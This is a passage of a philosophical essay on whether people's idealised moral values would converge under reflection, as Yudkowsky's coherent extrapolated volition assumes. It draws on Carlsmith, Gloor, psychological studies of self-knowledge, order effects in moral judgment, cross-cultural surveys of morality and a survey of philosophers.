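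History offers some evidence that knowledge alone would not make people's values agree. Another reader pointed out that Roman soldiers risked enslavement if captured, and that many Roman citizens were former slaves or descended from slaves. They knew what slavery was like, but they did not conclude that it was immoral. A defender of convergence can answer that the Romans knew the facts but lacked an argument. Each Roman thought that he and his family mattered, and consistency should have led him to see that strangers mattered too. But a Roman could consistently value his own family and expect other people to value theirs. To conclude that everyone matters equally, he needed a further moral belief, and the dispute is about whether reflection would have given it to him.

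Wei Dai had earlier raised the possibility that even a typical individual's morality might not become coherent, however carefully someone extrapolated it. Dai thought Yudkowsky's "right" would then refer to nothing, and he counted this against the theory because he thought the word should still mean something. He had no alternative that satisfied him, but he thought the correct answer had to be at least as good as acting on his current preferences, and having nothing to act on would be worse. He allowed that a better definition of "extrapolation" or "coherence" might rescue Yudkowsky's approach.

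Dai's objection is strongest if the incoherence affects every moral question. But a person might never settle whether it is good to create more happy people, and still reject cruelty however she reflected. "Right" could then have a definite meaning for cruelty but not for population size, which is less than Yudkowsky hoped for.

### What people know about their own wants

Extrapolating people's values requires finding out what those values are now. Muehlhauser and Helm reviewed psychological research and concluded that people are unreliable at reporting their own values. In one experiment, researchers showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes secretly swapped in the other one. Most participants did not notice and explained why they preferred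 a face they had just rejected. Some said they liked the woman's smile, although the woman they had actually chosen looked solemn.

Patients behaved similarly after surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of their brains. Researchers showed the word "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere, and he got up and walked away. When they asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. That explanation came from his left hemisphere, which controls most speech and had not seen the word.

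These studies show that people invent reasons for their choices, but those people may still have stable values underneath. Choosing between two faces is also trivial, and people might be harder to fool about whether they oppose torture. To show that moral judgments are unreliable too, Muehlhauser and Helm cite experiments in which the smell of fresh bread, a faint stink or a feeling of cleanliness affected people's answers. But when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the studies of disgust in 2015, they found that an unrelated disgusting experience had only a small effect on moral judgment, and perhaps none once they allowed for unpublished results.

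The review's evidence from neuroscience bears more directly on Yudkowsky's claim that the brain computes one function. At least two systems in the brain assign value to actions. One favors actions that brought rewards in the past, even if the situation has changed. The other represents possible results and plans how to reach those with high value. The two can conflict, as when a man who has decided to stop smoking finds that he has lit a cigarette.

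Muehlhauser and Helm see some hope in the possibility that the planning system on its own is consistent, even though people's choices are not. Each person might have a fairly consistent set of values, hidden by habits that she would disown if she understood where they came from. Researchers might then be able to recover her values from the planning system and extrapolate those. This would help Yudkowsky a good deal if it worked, but it assumes that the planning system represents the real person, and she won't always see it that way. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn reasons that he ought to turn in a runaway slave, finds that he can't do it, and is better for having failed to follow his reasoning.

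The review also explains how extrapolation could bring people's desires closer together. If Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists, their desires may converge to some degree. Some people also wish they had different desires. The review's example is a sociopath who reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help others. These examples show only that some differences would disappear, and Muehlhauser and Helm list the extent of convergence as an open question.

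### The same two arguments in a different order

A simple model shows how someone could hear every argument, make no mistakes, and still have no single set of reflective values. Ines divides 100 points of concern between people's happiness and their freedom to run their own lives. She starts with 50 points on each and will hear two arguments.

The *happiness argument* describes people whose own free choices ruined them, and the *freedom argument* describes contented people whose rulers decide everything for them. Each argument moves 20 points to the value it is named after from the other value, but it persuades only listeners who give that other value 50 points or fewer. Listeners who give freedom more than 50 points accept that it sometimes leads to ruin, and those who give happiness more than 50 points see nothing wrong with being contented.

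| Which argument Ines hears first | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|
| The happiness argument | Happiness 70, freedom 30 | No change, because she gives happiness more than 50 |
| The freedom argument | Happiness 30, freedom 70 | No change, because she gives freedom more than 50 |

Now suppose a proposed law would add one unit of happiness and remove one unit of freedom. If Ines heard the happiness argument first, the law scores 70 − 30, or +40, and she supports it. If she heard the freedom argument first, it scores 30 − 70, or −40, and she opposes it. In both cases she knows the same facts and has heard the same arguments. More time to think won't change her position, because she will reject the same argument again.

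Having Ines hear both arguments at once would only add a third candidate for her true values. Both would act on her starting position of 50, so their shifts would cancel out and she would stay there. Averaging the results of the two orders also gives 50 points each. Anyone who prefers this result needs a reason to think it represents Ines better than the other two, and she may disagree. She might think, for example, that nobody can judge the freedom argument properly until they have seen what freedom can do to people.

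The order in which people consider moral dilemmas influences their judgments, even if they are experts. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported an experiment in which professional philosophers and other people judged pairs of moral dilemmas, including versions of the trolley problem, in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's, and also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. In a later experiment, asking philosophers to reflect carefully did not remove the effect. These results make it harder to assume that training and reflection naturally remove the influence of order. But the philosophers reflected for only a few minutes, so the results don't show that order would still matter after the million years of reflection that Yudkowsky imagined.

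### No neutral way to improve a person

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that the difficulty goes beyond order, because there is no neutral standard for what counts as improving a person. He begins with a paperclip maximiser whose programmers wrote its goal in a particular slot in its program. They could make it cleverer and better informed, then check the slot to make sure its values hadn't changed. But they would not need to idealise the machine to learn what it values, since they could read the slot.

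Carlsmith assumes that human beings have no such slot, only desires, habits, principles and feelings, many of which conflict. Theories of idealised desire apply some process of improvement to these and treat the result as the person's true values. So nobody can choose the process by asking whether it preserves her true values, because there are no true values to compare the result with until the process has run.

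For example, suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. It is unclear whether her ideal self would have read it, because she would say afterwards that it had opened her eyes, but is more likely to call it brainwashing beforehand. Yudkowsky distinguished arguments from pills as ways of changing someone's values, but the novel falls somewhere between them.

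One way to choose a process is to use a standard that does not depend on anyone's attitudes, and the most plausible candidate is full information. It works well for a man who drinks petrol because he thinks it is gin. It is less useful to Giovanni, another of Carlsmith's characters, who has three beliefs that cannot all be true. He thinks it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ morally. With full information, he would know that he has to give up one of these beliefs, but not which one. If Hume was right, people cannot work out what to want for its own sake from facts, even if they know all of them.

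A fully informed person would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill his world with intricate machines that bounce light around. This galactic self says that the machines compute something wonderful that he can't explain to a human being, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The ordinary Carlsmith has to decide whether his better-informed self sees something precious or has simply become alien to him. Rosati had doubted that such a self would have authority over the person it came from. Carlsmith adds that a theory of idealised desire cannot settle this doubt by asking whether the galactic self is correct, because under that theory the galactic self's attitudes determine which answer is correct.

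Letting people choose their own method of improvement raises three problems. Someone who has conflicting values may also have conflicting views about how to resolve them. This approach also gives her opinions about methods a special status that needs defending. Suppose Harriet wants her colleague to fail but wishes she didn't. Most of us hope the wish will prevail, but both are desires, and it is not obvious why a desire about a desire should have more authority. Finally, people can choose badly. Someone could adopt a method that locks in his present prejudices before he has learned anything.

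We can't identify the right method of reflection by asking which one a person would choose if he were wiser, because we would then need to know which way of becoming wiser is right, and so on. Defining the right method this way is like saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would select. Requiring that people approve of the method after using it doesn't help, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips may be very grateful for the brainwashing.

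The last part of Yudkowsky's definition of coherent extrapolated volition, which requires the AI to extrapolate our wishes as we wish it to, has the same problem. If this refers to our present wishes, people who now favour a bad method are stuck with it. If it refers to our improved wishes, the AI needs the result of the extrapolation to decide how to carry it out.

Carlsmith thinks idealisation can still be useful despite these problems. Some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs a bald person has. Similarly, very few of the people he could plausibly become would spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be fairly sure that doing so would be a mistake by his own standards. The problems are most serious for questions on which plausible methods of idealisation disagree, and people are likely to want guidance most on those questions.

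### If other minds would diverge, why not other people?

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) asks whether Yudkowsky's reasons for fearing AI also apply to human beings. Yudkowsky holds that a mind's false beliefs get corrected because they lead to false predictions, but that its goals do not get corrected this way. A mind that resolves its inner conflicts could therefore end up with any of a huge number of consistent goals. His colleague Nate Soares expects the first powerful AIs to be messy collections of connected parts, and expects their behaviour to depend on exactly how they resolve the tensions among those parts. Carlsmith observes that human minds look much like this too.

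Humans have more in common with each other than with a machine, or with Yudkowsky's aliens who eat their babies. Carlsmith recalls in another essay that those aliens had the chance to change this part of their morality and, on reflection, kept it. But the greater similarity among humans does not show that they are alike enough for their values to agree after full reflection. Carlsmith calls strong convergence among humans a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He says the same of the more modest suggestion that people would try to avoid conclusions that depend on accidents, such as the order in which Ines hears her arguments.

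The answer depends on how quickly small differences in values grow. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is *fragile*, meaning that a future designed to satisfy almost all of our values could be worthless. A future without our dislike of boredom, for instance, might consist of one excellent experience repeated for ever. A future without our concern for reality might put everyone in a machine that feeds them pleasant illusions. Carlsmith replies that some of his friends would welcome futures like these. If they still did so after full reflection, then by Yudkowsky's reasoning their values would be about as bad, from his point of view, as a paperclip maximiser's.

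Moral theories that agree about everyday life can also disagree in extreme cases. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible may give to the same charities for decades as one who cares only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it to be empty. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares such theories to railway lines that share stations in the middle of a city but end on opposite sides of the map.

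Selfishness causes a different kind of divergence, which shared psychology doesn't prevent. Suppose Bob and Sally each want good things for themselves. Their minds could have the same design, including the same two-place function that scores outcomes by how well a given person does. But Bob supplies himself as the first input and Sally supplies herself, so they end up with different one-place functions. The evolutionary argument supports at most a common design, which doesn't guarantee that people will favour the same outcomes unless reflection also makes them impartial.

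Carlsmith thinks that plenty of people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, and he does not conclude that human beings are paperclip maximisers to one another. He also suspects that the comparison is misleading, because it imagines each person with total control. People with different values usually live together under laws, bargains and limits on power, and never find out what the others would do as dictators. One reader of the essay added that if every difference in values were a disaster, population growth would be bad for all of us, since it adds people who do not share our values exactly.

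These are good reasons not to fear our neighbours, but they are less helpful to a theory of what "right" means. Two people can live together peacefully even if "right" refers to a different function for each of them. For Yudkowsky's theory, even a small difference in their reflective values matters on the questions where it changes the answer.

### Would ideal reasoners agree?

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, says he would call himself a realist if philosophically skilled people, reasoning in ideal conditions, came to largely agree on what is valuable. They would also have to find the question clear enough to answer.

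Under the conditions Gloor describes, each person decides how to reflect and for how long. She has pleasant surroundings and a superintelligent adviser that knows every school of philosophy. She can also run simulations of herself, for example to see what she would have valued if she had read certain philosophers before a certain blog instead of after it. People can therefore look for the kind of order effect that misled Ines, but they would still have to decide what to do about any they found.

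Some realists reject the test because they think even the best reasoners could be wrong about a moral truth. Gloor says he doesn't understand what "true" would mean then. He dismisses the possibility too quickly, since we understand how a claim about the distant past could be true even though all the evidence for it is gone. But the realist does need to say what moral truth consists in if it is not what ideal reasoners would accept. Gloor grants that the chosen reasoners might agree only because they happened to share the same subjective values, so passing his test would not show that moral truths are stance-independent.

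Gloor also treats impartiality as essential to morality, and thinks that people in the past who lacked it were answering a different question. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it makes agreement easier by excluding Bob and Sally from the start. Defenders of Firth's theory faced a similar problem when they considered adding benevolence to the ideal observer's traits. Gloor expects competent reasoners to go on disagreeing even if morality requires impartiality.

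### Sixty societies and a survey of philosophers

Nobody can run Gloor's test, so the available evidence is about people who have not reflected fully. In the 1940s the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis collected moral sayings from many cultures to illustrate his view that human morality has been broadly similar everywhere. Carlsmith notes that Lewis did not claim the collection proved this view.

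Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked at the matter more systematically in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies from around the world for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperation:

- helping family
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting other people's property

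They found 962 such judgments, and 961 of them were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that he was not afraid of others. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to 256 societies, using a computer to search the records for words connected with the same seven themes. They found that the themes were widespread. Counting words is quicker than having people read the passages, but the counts are better evidence of what people talk about than of what they approve of.

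This much agreement makes it hard to believe that human moralities differ from one another as much as the pebble sorters' concerns differ from ours. But a society can praise all seven kinds of cooperation and still keep slaves, if it doesn't count slaves as members of the group. The results also don't show what people would do when the values conflict, as when a judge has to decide whether to convict her own brother. Much of the agreement may also arise because all societies face similar practical problems. People who need each other's help to get enough food have reason to return favours whatever they ultimately value, and they might agree less if they stopped needing help.

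Well-informed people also disagree. In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers, mainly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 responded. Of these, 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, which is about duties, 31% towards consequentialism, and 37% towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character. An earlier survey, in 2009, also found substantial support for all three. In one version of the trolley problem, the only way to save five people is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In the 2020 survey, 22% said they would push him and 56% said they would not. Asked about a machine that would give them a lifetime of pleasant illusions, 13% said they would enter it and 77% said they would refuse.

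These philosophers have heard most of the standard arguments, and many have thought about them for decades. Yet their disagreement doesn't show that reflection would leave people divided. Philosophers build careers on defending positions, and journals reward them for finding something to dispute. They also disagree about free will and the nature of time, where many of them think there is a single correct answer. One discovery could end Johnny and Abir's disagreement, and philosophers may lack an argument that would end theirs. The surveys are still some evidence against the idea that a good education and a few decades of thought are enough to bring people to agreement.

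Present agreement is weak evidence that human values would agree after full reflection, because it may hide values that would diverge if circumstances changed. Present disagreement is also weak evidence that they wouldn't, since it may depend on mistakes that further reflection would correct. Researchers could get better evidence by following the same people as they learned and argued, varying the order of the arguments, and checking whether their views moved closer together and whether those who began alike stayed alike. Even this would cover only a small early part of the reflection Yudkowsky has in mind.

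Recent work has moved away from relying on convergence. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether a future society would come to hold the correct moral views and be motivated to act on them. They think such widespread agreement is unlikely, but they are more hopeful about compromise between groups that care about different things. For example, if one group wants wilderness and another wants large cities, each can trade land that matters little to it for land that matters more.

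### One answer, a few answers or none

If everyone would reach the same values, whatever order they heard the arguments in and whichever sensible method they used, "right" would name the same function whenever a human used it. People who disagreed about abortion would be disagreeing about the same subject, and at least one side would be mistaken. Chappell thought Yudkowsky's theory could not guarantee this. Chappell's other worry, that everyone's deepest values might be mistaken, would remain even if everyone agreed.

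If people would instead settle into a few stable groups, Yudkowsky's view would imply that "right" has a separate meaning for each group and that some disputes are merely verbal. Jackson and Pettit were willing to accept this result. Two people who understood everything would have nothing left to discover about such a dispute, but they could still bargain, vote or fight over what to do. Robinson's objection to Jackson would also apply, since people alive today would not know which group they belonged to.

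The third possibility is that the answer varies even for a single person. A defender of Yudkowsky could then say that an act is definitely right, in a given speaker's sense of the word, if she would approve of it under *every* acceptable way of idealising her, and definitely wrong if she would disapprove under every one. If her verdict varies between them, there is no fact of the matter. Torturing someone for fun would be wrong for Ines whichever argument she heard first, while the proposed law would be neither right nor wrong. This partly answers Dai, because "right" still means something. But somebody has to decide which idealisations are acceptable. If those accepted for the altruist include one in which she reads the egoist novel, many of her firmest convictions may have no definite truth-value.

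Carlsmith draws the more radical conclusion that people partly create their values by choosing, and that they can take advice from their imagined better selves but need not obey them. A friend of his was distressed to think that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that this would be just one more fact about his friend, who was free to reject the Voldemort even if every method of idealisation led there. This removes the distress, but also much of what attracted people to idealisation, because if the friend can reject every improved version of himself, it is no longer clear what would make his choice a mistake.

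Uncertainty about which of these outcomes is correct also affects how much anyone should trust reflection now. Some people argue that we should act as though our values would converge, because if they wouldn't, all outcomes are equally good and we have nothing to lose. Gloor disagrees. A person with no settled views about what matters may well gain from relying on a long process of reflection. But someone who is already sure that she wants to relieve suffering has something to lose, since she might abandon that goal merely because of the order in which she read different books.
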